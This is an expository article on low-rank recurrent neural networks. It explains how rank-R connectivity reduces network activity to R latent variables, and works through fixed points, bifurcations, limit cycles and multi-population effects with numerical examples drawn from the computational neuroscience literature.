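# Low-rank recurrent neural networks and the interpretation of their dynamics

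## Recurrent networks, flow fields and the meaning of rank

A recurrent neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, whose connections form loops, so each neuron's activity depends on the earlier activity of the others. Neuroscientists use these networks to model brain circuits, and engineers have used them to process speech, text and other sequences. In a low-rank recurrent network, a few lists of numbers, each with one number per neuron, determine the strength of every connection. A handful of variables can then describe the activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the equations for those variables follow directly from the connection strengths.

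### The rate equation and its training

Most of the research uses one standard model. Each of N neurons has an activation xᵢ, roughly the total input current that reaches it, which changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Σₛ Iᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ uₛ(t).

The term −xᵢ is a leak that makes the activation decay to zero when there is no input, and time is measured in units of that decay's time constant. The transfer function φ turns an activation into a firing rate, which in a biological neuron is the frequency of its electrical impulses. The usual choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is nearly a straight line of slope one around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. The weight Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The signals uₛ(t) come from outside the network, and the input vector I⁽ˢ⁾ lists how strongly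 signal s reaches each neuron. The model omits a lot of biology, as Valente (2022) acknowledges in *Low-rank network models of neural computations*, but it can still produce complex behavior.

The network's output, or readout, is a weighted sum of firing rates, z(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ(t)). To train a network, a modeler chooses a target value for z during certain parts of each trial and defines a loss, usually the squared difference between the readout and the target. A computer simulates the rate equation in small time steps, then calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule backward from the last step to the first, a procedure called backpropagation through time. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats until the readout follows the target. For example, in *The interplay between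 randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) started networks of 256 neurons from small or random recurrent weights and let the algorithm change the recurrent, input and readout weights without constraint.

A trained network is hard to interpret, even for the people who trained it. With 256 neurons, J has 65,536 entries. No single entry has a meaning of its own, because one neuron's effect on the output runs through many loops and depends, through φ, on how active every neuron along the way is. Schuessler and colleagues found that when training begins from substantial random weights, the learned changes are small by comparison, so most of the final matrix is left over from the start. Many different matrices also solve the same task. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent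 neural circuits*, describe the result of conventional training as "a single point in a vast space of task-compatible solutions". *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a research summary from Omri Barak's laboratory at the Technion, compares the problem to biology, where roughly understanding the laws of evolution does not tell us how a specific organism works.

### State space and flow fields

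One approach is to study how the activity changes over time. At any moment the N activations are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional space, the state space, and over time the point traces a path. The rate equation assigns a direction and a speed of motion to every point, and this assignment is the flow field. The review *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. With the flow field, one can follow the pendulum's swing from any starting state.

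A single neuron that excites itself is enough to show the remaining terms. Let its connection to itself have weight 2 and let there be no input, so that

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x).

At x = 0.5 the right-hand side is about 0.42, so the activation rises. At x = 3 it is about −1.01, so the activation falls. At x ≈ 1.915 the leak and the self-excitation cancel, so the activation stays constant. Such a point is called a fixed point. There is another at −1.915, by symmetry, and a third at zero.

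The three fixed points differ in stability. If a small disturbance pushes x away from 1.915, the flow brings it back, because the slope of the right-hand side there is negative (about −0.83). The same holds at −1.915. At zero the slope is +1, and any disturbance grows until the activation settles at one of the outer points. The neuron therefore has two resting states and can store one bit. A constant positive input larger than about 0.53 removes the lower fixed point, and if it lasts long enough to carry x past zero, the neuron stays in the upper state after the input ends. With a self-connection of 0.5 instead of 2, zero would be the only fixed point, and the activation would return to it after any input ended.

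In a network of many neurons, a fixed point can be a saddle, stable in some directions and unstable in others. There can also be a line of fixed points, along which the state stays wherever an input has moved it, so that its position adds up past inputs. Close to any fixed point the flow is approximately linear, and the standard tools for linear systems apply. Sussillo and Barak based a method on this in *Opening the black box* (2013). They searched a trained network's state space numerically for fixed points and regions of very slow flow, and linearized the dynamics around them. In each of their three high-dimensional examples, one of which was a three-bit memory, they could infer the network's mechanism from those points and the linearized flow.

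The method shows what the activity does, but not why these weights produce this flow. A flow field in 256 dimensions also cannot be drawn. Both problems become much smaller when J has low rank.

### Rank, worked in numbers

The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent rows, which always equals the number of its independent columns. The simplest matrices have rank one, and each of them is the outer product of two vectors: the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of one vector times the j-th number of the other. Take N = 3, m = (1, 2, 2) and n = (9, 0, 12), and divide by N, as is the convention for these networks, so that Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/3. The rows of J are then

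(3, 0, 4)
(6, 0, 8)
(6, 0, 8).

Every row of J is a multiple of n and every column is a multiple of m. If the firing rates are (0.5, 0.9, −0.25), multiplying them by J row by row gives a recurrent input of (0.5, 1, 1). A shorter calculation gives the same answer. Multiplying the rates by the corresponding entries of n, adding the products and dividing by 3 gives (4.5 + 0 − 3)/3 = 0.5, and multiplying m by 0.5 gives (0.5, 1, 1). The recurrent input is therefore always a multiple of m, and n determines how the rates set that multiple. The second neuron's rate has no influence because its entry in n is zero. Rates of (0.8, 0.9, −0.6) would produce no recurrent input because their weighted sum is zero.

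The vectors m and n play different roles, and their names should reflect this, but the literature is inconsistent. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, call m the right vector and n the left, after the eigenvectors of the matrix. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, call m the left vector and n the right, after its singular vectors. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* describes them more clearly, with n as the input-selection vector and m as the output vector. Calling n the "selection vector" and m the "output vector" avoids the confusion.

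Multiplying the example matrix by m gives 11m. The factor 11 is the overlap of the two vectors, which is their scalar product divided by N, or (9 + 0 + 24)/3. For small activity, the overlap plays the same role as the self-connection in the single neuron above, because it measures how strongly activity along m feeds back onto itself.

Matrices of higher rank are sums of such outer products. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

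J = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the vectors uᵣ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the vectors vᵣ likewise, and the singular values sᵣ are positive or zero and run from largest to smallest. The superscript T marks the vector as a row, so that each product uᵣvᵣᵀ is an outer product. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. In the example there is just one, s₁ = 15, with u₁ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and v₁ = (3/5, 0, 4/5).

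Rank in this strict sense can change even when the matrix barely does. Replacing the zero in the first row of the example with 0.1 raises the rank to two, but the singular values become 15.0 and 0.09, and the second is small because the matrix is still close to rank one. Researchers who examine trained networks therefore look at the sizes of the singular values, and often truncate the sum by keeping only the R largest terms.

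A network of rank R has the connectivity

J = (1/N) Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾n⁽ʳ⁾ᵀ, with r running from 1 to R,

and R is much smaller than N. The saving is large. A full matrix for 512 neurons has 262,144 entries, while a rank-one matrix of the same size needs 1,024 numbers. More important for interpretation, recurrent input can only push the state along the R output vectors, so the flow field that matters has R dimensions plus those that the external inputs add.

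### Where low-rank designs came from

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic describe how several groups arrived at low-rank connectivity while working on other problems. John Hopfield's 1982 memory network stores patterns of activity as stable states by adding one rank-one term to the weights for each pattern. In the classical rule, the pattern serves as both the output vector and the selection vector of its term.

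Echo-state networks, which Herbert Jaeger and Harald Haas described in 2004, and FORCE learning, which David Sussillo and Larry Abbott introduced in 2009, both begin with a large random network and leave its internal connections unchanged. Training adjusts the readout weights w, and a fixed feedback vector m sends the readout z back into the network. The neurons then receive the extra input m z = (1/N) m wᵀφ(x), which is the same input they would receive if the matrix (1/N) m wᵀ were added to the random weights. Each feedback loop is therefore equivalent to one rank-one term, with the readout weights as the selection vector. The Neural Engineering Framework of Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson, a method for building networks that carry out a prescribed computation, uses the same kind of loop. In a 2013 theory of spiking networks, a similar form follows from the requirement that neurons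 represent information efficiently.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (*Neuron*, 2018) drew on this convergence to propose that low-rank structure added to random connections could serve as a common framework. They showed that activity in such networks is low-dimensional and can be predicted from the geometry of the output vectors, the selection vectors and the inputs. They then chose vectors to make networks perform particular tasks. For example, a network will respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B if the selection vector n equals the input pattern of A and the output vector m equals the readout weights. Stimulus A then drives activity along m, where the readout picks it up, and B does not. Rank two was enough for tasks in which the correct response to a stimulus depends on context.

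Theorists built these networks by hand. They showed that low-rank connectivity is sufficient for such tasks, but not that trained networks or brains work this way.

### The tasks

Later work mostly trains networks on the same few tasks, several of them simplified from experiments with monkeys. Valente describes one in which macaques watched a cloud of jittering dots and moved their eyes to report whether the dots drifted left or right on average. The perceptual decision task keeps only the noisy evidence and the choice from this experiment. The context-dependent version is based on an experiment in which the dots also varied in color, and a cue told the animal whether to report color or motion.

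| Task | Inputs | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory | Positive and negative pulses in two or more separate channels | For each channel, the sign of its latest pulse |
| Perceptual decision | One noisy signal whose mean is positive or negative | +1 for a positive mean, −1 for a negative one |
| Context-dependent decision | Two noisy signals and two context cues, of which one is on in each trial | The sign of the average of the signal that the active cue indicates |
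| Delayed discrimination | Two positive pulses with a delay between them and another delay afterward | Which pulse was larger |
| Delayed match-to-sample | A sample stimulus, a delay, then a test stimulus | Whether the two stimuli were the same |
| K-back | A random number of pulses, each −1 or 1 | The value of the K-th last pulse |

Schuessler and colleagues used a two-channel flip-flop task, a context-dependent decision task and a delayed discrimination task. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023) includes the perceptual decision task under the name sensory evidence accumulation. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) used the perceptual and context-dependent decision tasks and delayed match-to-sample. They added K-back because they considered the context-dependent decision and delayed match-to-sample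 particularly prone to low-dimensional solutions. K-back requires the network to hold at least K bits at once, and they expected it to need a rank of at least K. This matters for much of the evidence in this field, because a low-rank solution is unsurprising when a task has one output and requires the network to remember one quantity.

### Two open matters

Research on low-rank recurrent networks has to establish what the reduction to a few variables explains and how widely it applies. The reduction is attractive as an explanation because the complete flow field of a rank-one or rank-two network fits on a page. *A ghost mechanism* (2025), a study of why networks sometimes learn a task abruptly, begins with low-rank networks because their low-dimensional portraits directly show mechanisms that emerge during training. A fuller explanation would also identify which features of the weights produce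 the flow and correctly predict what happens when someone silences a group of neurons.

It is harder to establish how widely low-rank theory applies, because most artificial networks are trained without any limit on rank, and nobody imposes one on a brain. Schuessler and colleagues found that unconstrained training changed the weights by a matrix of approximately low rank, which gives some reason to think the theory extends to these networks. More recent results are mixed. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) tested trained networks, reduced to their leading singular components, on trials with unfamiliar distributions of speed. The reduced networks still performed well when a cue was present, but were substantially impaired when it was absent.

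## How a rank-R network reduces to R latent variables

The equations for the latent variables of a low-rank network follow exactly from the rate equation. A further step replaces a sum over all neurons with a few overlaps and an average slope, but it assumes a very large network with randomly drawn connectivity vectors. These assumptions may not hold for trained networks, which have finite size and whose weights come from an optimizer.

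### The exact equations

Inserting the rank-R connectivity into the rate equation gives, for the vector x of all N activations,

dx/dt = −x + Σᵣ m⁽ʳ⁾ [(1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ φ(xⱼ)] + Σₛ I⁽ˢ⁾ uₛ(t).

Each square bracket contains a single number. Apart from the leak, every term on the right therefore points along an output vector or an input vector, and the leak only pulls x straight toward the origin. If x starts as a combination of these vectors, it remains one:

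x(t) = Σᵣ κᵣ(t) m⁽ʳ⁾ + Σₛ ũₛ(t) I⁽ˢ⁾.

The set of all such combinations is the span of the vectors, and the coordinates κᵣ are the latent variables. A network that starts at rest, with every activation at zero, starts inside the span. Putting this sum into the rate equation and comparing the coefficients of each vector gives

dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ φ(Σₗ κₗ mⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ + Σₛ ũₛ Iⱼ⁽ˢ⁾)

dũₛ/dt = −ũₛ + uₛ(t).

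The second equation makes ũₛ a smoothed copy of the input signal that lags it by about one time constant. The network's activity doesn't affect ũₛ, so R equations remain for R unknowns. Beiran and colleagues derive these equations for output vectors perpendicular to the input vectors, but the vectors only need to be linearly independent. If an input vector coincides with an output vector, its signal is added to the equation for that output vector's latent variable.

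These equations hold for any number of neurons, any vectors and any transfer function. The three-neuron example from the explanation of rank, with m = (1, 2, 2) and n = (9, 0, 12), is small enough to check by hand. Without input, the activations are κ, 2κ and 2κ, and with φ = tanh the whole network obeys

dκ/dt = −κ + (9 tanh κ + 12 tanh 2κ)/3 = −κ + 3 tanh κ + 4 tanh 2κ.

The slope at κ = 0 is −1 + 3 + 8 = 10, which is the overlap of 11 minus the leak. The network has two stable fixed points, almost exactly at κ = 7 and κ = −7, where all three neurons are saturated.

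If the network starts outside the span, its initial state has a part ξ that is perpendicular to all the output and input vectors. Neither the recurrent nor the external input has a component along ξ, so only the leak acts on it, and it shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. After five time constants, less than 1% of it remains. Until then, ξ contributes to the argument of φ, so predicting κ requires knowing ξ as well as the present values of the latent variables. It can be treated as one more input with a decaying signal.

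This can change the outcome permanently. Suppose the three-neuron network starts at (2, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to m, so that κ = 0. By the equation above, κ should stay at zero, but the first neuron's rate is tanh 2 ≈ 0.96, and its entry of 9 in n makes κ rise at an initial speed of about 2.9. The network ends up near κ = 7. If it starts at (−2, 1, 0) instead, it ends up near κ = −7. The part of the initial state perpendicular to m therefore determines which fixed point the network reaches, even though that part soon vanishes.

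### From a sum over neurons to an overlap and a gain

The exact equations still contain a sum over N neurons, which requires every neuron's loadings, its entries in the vectors m, n and I. If φ were the identity, the sum would separate at once. For one output vector and one input,

(1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ (κmⱼ + ũIⱼ) = sκ + qũ,

where s is the overlap of n with m and q is the overlap of n with I. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, use this case as the starting point for a theory of learning. Starting from rest, a linear rank-one network with one input and one readout produces an output that depends on just four numbers: s, q, and the overlaps of the readout weights with m and I. This is also exact at any size. But a linear network cannot hold one of two stable states, as a memory for a single bit requires.

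With a nonlinear transfer function, the sum generally depends on more than the overlaps. It simplifies if N is very large and each neuron's loadings are drawn independently from the same joint Gaussian distribution. We take the means to be zero and use angle brackets for averages over neurons. The derivation has three steps.

1. By the law of large numbers, the sum approaches the expected value ⟨nφ(x)⟩, with x = κm + ũI. The typical error shrinks as 1/√N.
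2. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so the activations across the network have a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is zero and its variance is Δ = κ²⟨m²⟩ + ũ²⟨I²⟩ + 2κũ⟨mI⟩.
3. The loading n splits into a part proportional to x and a remainder independent of x. The remainder contributes nothing to the average. For the other part, integration by parts gives ⟨xφ(x)⟩ = Δ⟨φ′(x)⟩, where φ′ is the slope of φ.

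Together these steps give

⟨nφ(x)⟩ = (sκ + qũ) G(Δ), with G(Δ) = ⟨φ′(x)⟩.

The third step is known as Stein's lemma. The result is the linear expression multiplied by the average gain G, the mean slope of the transfer function at the neurons' present activations. As activity grows, more neurons move onto the flat parts of φ, G falls, and every coupling weakens by the same factor. For rank R the equations are

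dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + G(Δ) [Σₗ Sᵣₗ κₗ + Σₛ qᵣₛ ũₛ].

Here Sᵣₗ, an entry of the R-by-R overlap matrix S, is the overlap of n⁽ʳ⁾ with m⁽ˡ⁾, and qᵣₛ is the overlap of n⁽ʳ⁾ with I⁽ˢ⁾. The product of an overlap and the gain G is an effective coupling. Beiran and colleagues point out that the latent variables seem to interact linearly in this form, although the equations describe the full nonlinear dynamics. The nonlinearity is all in G, which depends on the latent variables through Δ.

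The first step requires a large network, and the other two require Gaussian loadings. If the loadings have non-zero means, the product of n's mean and the average firing rate appears as an additional term, and the activations are no longer centered on zero. If the neurons form several populations with different Gaussian distributions, each population has its own gain.

Training does not guarantee Gaussian loadings. Ger and Barak trained a nonlinear rank-one network on a one-bit flip-flop task and found that its output closely matched that of the reduced equations. The loadings also stayed close to Gaussian throughout training when the learning rate was small. With larger learning rates, or with the Adam optimizer, the loadings became less Gaussian and the theory's predictions diverged from the simulations. One therefore has to check whether a trained network's loadings are close to Gaussian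 before using the reduced equations. If they are not, the exact equations, which sum over neurons, still apply.

In the nonlinear network, the gain depends on ⟨m²⟩, ⟨I²⟩ and ⟨mI⟩, none of which affects the output of the linear network. Under the Gaussian assumption, seven numbers therefore determine the behavior of a rank-one network with one input and one readout, compared with four in the linear case.

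### A rank-one network with two stable states

Ger and Barak use the transfer function φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), where erf is the error function. It looks much like tanh, but its average gain G has a simple formula. Its slope is exp(−πx²/4), and averaging the slope over a Gaussian with mean zero and variance Δ gives G = 1/√(1 + πΔ/2).

Take a network of rank one without input, and let m have unit variance, so that Δ = κ². Then

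dκ/dt = −κ + sκ/√(1 + πκ²/2).

Zero is always a fixed point. At any other fixed point the square root has to equal s, which is possible only if s is greater than 1. The solutions are

κ = ±√(2(s² − 1)/π).

The slope of the right-hand side is s − 1 at zero and −(1 − 1/s²) at the other two fixed points. For s = 2, the outer fixed points are at about ±1.38 and have slope −0.75, so they are stable, while zero has slope +1 and is unstable. Between 0 and 1.38, κ increases, and it does so fastest near κ = 0.61, where its speed is 0.36. Above 1.38, κ decreases, with a speed of 0.52 at κ = 2. The flow for negative κ is the mirror image.

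Like the single self-exciting neuron, the network stores one bit, but now the whole network holds it. In the upper state, neuron j has activation 1.38mⱼ, so a neuron with mⱼ = 1 is at 1.38 and one with mⱼ = −0.5 is at −0.69. In the lower state, all the signs are reversed. Since m has mean zero, the average activity is close to zero in both states, and an experimenter who measured only that average could not tell the two states apart.

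The behavior changes at s = 1. Below that, zero is the only fixed point, and activity decays to it with a time constant of 1/(1 − s), which is 10 when s = 0.9. At s = 1, the slope at zero vanishes and the decay is much slower than exponential. Just above 1, two stable fixed points split off from zero (a pitchfork bifurcation), at ±0.11 for s = 1.01 and ±0.37 for s = 1.1. In simulations of 1,000 tanh neurons by Beiran and colleagues, networks with weak overlap likewise decayed to zero, and those with strong overlap settled in a non-zero state.

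Part of this result also holds at finite N. In any finite rank-one network whose transfer function passes through zero with slope one, the slope of the flow at κ = 0 is exactly the overlap minus one. The fixed point at zero therefore becomes unstable when the actual overlap of the two vectors exceeds 1. The positions of the outer fixed points, and the claim that there are only two of them, depend on the Gaussian limit.

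The actual overlap also differs from the intended one when the loadings are random draws. Suppose a modeler builds n by multiplying m by 1.05 and adding independent noise of unit variance. With 1,000 neurons, the overlap has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.06, so roughly one network in five falls below the threshold and has no memory. At an intended overlap of 2, the standard deviation is about 0.09, which is far too small to bring the overlap below the threshold.

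### Adding an input

A constant input u along a vector I adds a second dimension to the activity. Once the filtered input has settled at u, the state is x = κm + uI. If I also has unit variance and is uncorrelated with m, the latent variable obeys

dκ/dt = −κ + (sκ + qu)/√(1 + π(κ² + u²)/2).

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic distinguish three geometric arrangements of I, m and n. Their networks also contain a random matrix, and they define κ as the weighted sum of firing rates (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼφ(xⱼ), which equals the coordinate along m only at equilibrium. The equation above still gives the same three cases.

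When all three vectors are perpendicular, s = 0 and q = 0, so nothing drives κ and it decays to zero. The activity is then uI, a copy of the input pattern, and the recurrent connections contribute nothing to it.

An input perpendicular to n can still affect a bistable network, because it lowers the gain. For s = 2 and q = 0, the non-zero fixed points satisfy κ² + u² = 1.91. They are at ±1.38 without input and at ±0.95 when u = 1, and they disappear when u reaches 1.38. A strong input perpendicular to n can therefore erase the stored bit. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also find that external inputs suppress bistability.

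**The input overlaps with n, but m does not.** Here s = 0 and q is not zero. The network has a single equilibrium for each input, and κ rises smoothly with u. For q = 1, κ is 0.57 at u = 1 and 0.75 at u = 3, and it levels off at 0.80. The input's overlap with n drives activity along m, so the activity lies in the plane of m and I while the input is on. When the input ends, κ returns to zero.

This arrangement underlies the network that responds to stimulus A and ignores stimulus B. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use the network to predict that, in experiments, responses to A should occupy two dimensions and responses to B only one. They also predict that pairs of neurons that contribute strongly to the main directions of the response to A should be more strongly connected than average, while the response to B should show no such relation. They caution that this correlation might be hard to detect,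 because very weak structured connections are enough for the task.

**The vectors m and n overlap strongly.** If s is greater than 1 and the input also overlaps with n, the input pushes κ toward one of the two stable states. For s = 2 and q = 1, a network in the lower state stays there as long as u is below about 0.40. Above that value the lower fixed point no longer exists and κ rises to the upper one, so a gradual increase in u causes a sudden jump in κ. As with the single neuron, the switch is permanent if the input lasts long enough.

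Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this jump to detect whether a noisy signal was on average stronger than a threshold. The network has to average out the noise, so κ should respond slowly. Its response time depends on s. In the erf example, small disturbances around a stable state decay with a time constant of 1/(1 − 1/s²), which is 1.3 for s = 2 and about 11 for s = 1.05. But a smaller s also brings the stable states closer together and lowers the input needed for a jump. In their rank-one network, the averaging time and the threshold depend on the same overlap, so very long averaging is possible only with a very low threshold. Their rank-two design lets a modeler set the averaging time and the threshold independently.

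### Rank two and the overlap matrix

With two latent variables, the overlap matrix S has four entries. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each latent variable feeds back onto itself, and the other two measure how strongly each drives the other. The eigenvalues of S include all the non-zero eigenvalues of the N-by-N matrix J. Multiplying J by an output vector m⁽ˡ⁾ gives S₁ₗm⁽¹⁾ + S₂ₗm⁽²⁾, so J acts on combinations of the output vectors as S acts on their coefficients.

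Near zero activity, the gain is 1 and the latent variables follow dκ/dt = −κ + Sκ, where κ now stands for the pair (κ₁, κ₂). This linear approximation holds for any finite network if φ is smooth with slope 1 at zero. Activity near zero dies out if both eigenvalues of S have real parts below 1, and grows if either real part is above 1.

The gain determines where the growth stops. In the Gaussian limit without input, dκ/dt = −κ + G(Δ)Sκ, so a fixed point requires G(Δ)Sκ = κ. At a nonzero fixed point, the pair κ is therefore an eigenvector of S with some eigenvalue λ, and the gain has fallen to 1/λ. Every real eigenvalue above 1 produces two such points, one on each side of zero.

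At most one of these pairs is stable. At the fixed points for λ, a disturbance along the eigenvector of another eigenvalue λ′ changes at the rate −1 + λ′/λ. If λ′ > λ, the disturbance grows and the fixed point is a saddle. Beiran and colleagues show that these rates stay the same when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular.

The eigenvalues are complex, α ± iω, when one latent variable excites the other, the other inhibits it, and this interaction is strong enough to outweigh any difference between their self-couplings. The state then rotates around zero, spiraling inward if α is below 1 and approaching a closed loop, called a limit cycle, if α is above 1. On the limit cycle, the gain is 1/α and the state advances by ω/α radians per time constant.

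The following examples use the erf transfer function and uncorrelated output vectors of unit variance.

| Rows of S | Eigenvalues | Behavior without input |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5) | 0.8 and 0.2 | Decay to zero |
| (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5) | 0.5 ± i | Decay to zero in a spiral |
| (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) | 2 and −1 | Two stable states, with κ₁ = κ₂ = ±0.98 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) | 2 and 1.5 | Two stable states at κ₁ = ±1.38 and two saddles at κ₂ = ±0.89 |
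| (1.5, −0.75) and (0.75, 1.5) | 1.5 ± 0.75i | Oscillation on a circle of radius 0.89, with a period of 12.6 time constants |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2, twice | A ring of fixed points with radius 1.38 |

In the third example, neither latent variable could sustain itself alone, because both self-couplings are below 1, but their mutual excitation makes the network bistable. The diagonal entries of S are therefore not enough to predict how a network will behave.

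The ring in the last example exists only in the infinite network. Like a line of fixed points, it could store a continuous quantity, such as an angle. In a finite network, the sampled loadings make the two eigenvalues slightly unequal, which destroys most of the fixed points. Beiran and colleagues simulated such networks and found that the activity quickly approached the predicted ring, then drifted slowly along it to one of the remaining stable fixed points, of which there were usually two. A finite network can therefore store an arbitrary angle only temporarily.

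Increasing the rank adds latent variables, saddles and unstable cycles. If each neuron's loadings come from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution and the eigenvalues are distinct, it does not add stable fixed points beyond the first pair. In such a network, a single gain multiplies every coupling. Activity along the strongest direction lowers this gain until that activity stops growing, and at that gain, activity along every weaker direction decays.

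## Populations of neurons and the dynamics a given rank allows

A rank-one network without input has one latent variable, so after transients die away, its state can only move along a line. It cannot oscillate, because it would have to pass the same point in both directions, and the flow field has only one direction at each point. Rank two is enough for oscillation but not for chaos, which requires at least three variables if the flow field does not change over time. These limits hold for any choice of loadings.

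Within the limits set by the rank, the distribution of loadings across neurons determines the flow field. A rank-one network, whose latent dynamics lie on a line, can have two stable fixed points or twenty, depending on this distribution. Beiran and colleagues therefore treat the rank and the number of populations as independent settings. The rank sets the number of latent variables, and the populations shape the flow field those variables follow.

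### The Gaussian-mixture model

In a network of rank R with K inputs, each neuron has 2R + K loadings, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. For example, a rank-one network of N neurons with one input corresponds to a cloud of N points in three dimensions. In the Gaussian-mixture model, the cloud consists of P clusters, called populations. Each neuron belongs to population p with probability αₚ, and its loadings come from that population's Gaussian distribution, which has its own means and covariances. Because populations are defined statistically, neurons in the same population need not share a cell type, and two populations can have the same means and differ only in their covariances.

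If every population is very large, the derivation for a single Gaussian applies to each population separately, and the contributions add up in proportion to αₚ. The result is the effective-circuit equation,

dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + ãᵣ + Σₗ σ̃ᵣₗ κₗ + Σₛ q̃ᵣₛ ũₛ,

with

σ̃ᵣₗ = Σₚ αₚ σᵣₗ⁽ᵖ⁾ Gₚ

q̃ᵣₛ = Σₚ αₚ qᵣₛ⁽ᵖ⁾ Gₚ

ãᵣ = Σₚ αₚ aᵣ⁽ᵖ⁾ Fₚ.

The term −κᵣ is the leak. The effective coupling σ̃ᵣₗ measures how strongly latent variable l drives latent variable r. Each population contributes σᵣₗ⁽ᵖ⁾, the covariance of n⁽ʳ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ among its neurons, multiplied by its share of the network and its average gain Gₚ. The coupling q̃ᵣₛ measures how strongly input s drives latent variable r, and is calculated in the same way from the covariance of n⁽ʳ⁾ and I⁽ˢ⁾. The last term, ãᵣ, appears only if the loadings in n⁽ʳ⁾ have a non-zero mean aᵣ⁽ᵖ⁾ in some population. It multiplies that mean by the population's average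 firing rate Fₚ.

Both Gₚ and Fₚ depend on the mean and variance of the activations in population p. In a rank-one network without input, the mean is κ times the mean of the population's m loadings, and the variance is κ² times their variance. A population with large m loadings therefore saturates at a much smaller κ than one with small loadings. As κ grows, the balance between the populations shifts, and the effective couplings can change in relative size or even in sign.

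### What the limit for one population assumes

Beiran and colleagues derive the maximum of two stable nonzero fixed points for networks with infinitely many neurons, no input, zero-mean loadings, and an overlap matrix with real, distinct eigenvalues. Their transfer function, tanh, is symmetric, so these fixed points come in pairs on opposite sides of zero. Its average gain falls steadily as activity grows, so each eigenvalue above 1 yields just one pair.

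Assuming zero means simplifies the analysis, but the limit depends on this assumption. Take a rank-one network with one population and the erf transfer function of the earlier examples. Let the loadings in m have mean 1 and variance 0.1, let those in n have mean 3, and let their covariance be −2.5. Near zero, the means contribute 3 to the feedback and the covariance subtracts 2.5. The remaining 0.5 is too little to overcome the leak, so zero is stable. At larger κ most neurons saturate, which reduces their gain and with it the covariance's negative contribution, but their average firing rate stays high. One population with non-zero means can therefore have three stable states at rank one, here at zero and about ±2.58, separated by unstable fixed points at about ±0.85.

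Limit cycles are consistent with this bound, because a cycle contains no fixed points. If the eigenvalues with the largest real part are a complex pair with real part above 1, the network has a stable cycle and no stable fixed point. If a real eigenvalue is the largest, the two fixed points are stable and any cycle is unstable. Beiran and colleagues simulated a rank-three network of this second kind, with a real eigenvalue of 1.6 and a complex pair with real part 1.2. In the infinite network, activity that starts exactly in the plane of the cycle keeps circling, but in networks of 1,000 neurons, small sampling errors pushed it out of the plane and it always ended at one of the two fixed points.

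A ring of fixed points requires two equal eigenvalues, so it falls outside the assumptions. No point on the ring is stable in the strict sense, because a small displacement along the ring neither grows nor decays. With rank R and R equal eigenvalues above 1, the fixed points form a sphere in the R-dimensional latent space.

### More populations, more stable states

With a second population, a rank-one network can have three stable states even when all means are zero. In an example by Beiran and colleagues, each population contains half of the neurons. In population A, the covariance of m and n is −10 and the variance of m is 1.98. In population B, the covariance is 4.5 and the variance of m is only 0.02. The latent variable follows

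dκ/dt = −κ + (−5 G_A + 2.25 G_B) κ,

and the fixed points away from zero are the values of κ at which the bracket equals 1. They used tanh, but the numbers are easier to follow with the erf function, for which G_A = 1/√(1 + 3.11κ²) and G_B = 1/√(1 + 0.0314κ²).

| κ | Gain of A | Gain of B | Total feedback | Direction of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.75 | none (stable fixed point) |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 | −0.25 | toward zero |
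| 2.69 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 1 | none (unstable fixed point) |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 1.13 | away from zero |
| 7.13 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 1 | none (stable fixed point) |

Near zero, population A dominates and returns the activity to zero. At larger κ, A saturates first because its m loadings are about ten times as large as those of B, and the positive feedback through B then dominates. κ grows until B begins to saturate too. The same happens at negative κ, so the network can rest at κ = 0 or κ = ±7.13.

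The two populations together have an overlap of −2.75 and an m of unit variance. A single zero-mean Gaussian population with the same values has only one fixed point, at zero. So the overlap, which determined the dynamics of the single-population network, no longer predicts how many stable states the network can have. Populations that saturate at other values of κ, with covariances of alternating sign, add more stable states along the same line. At higher rank, a network with several populations can also have both a stable limit cycle and stable fixed points.

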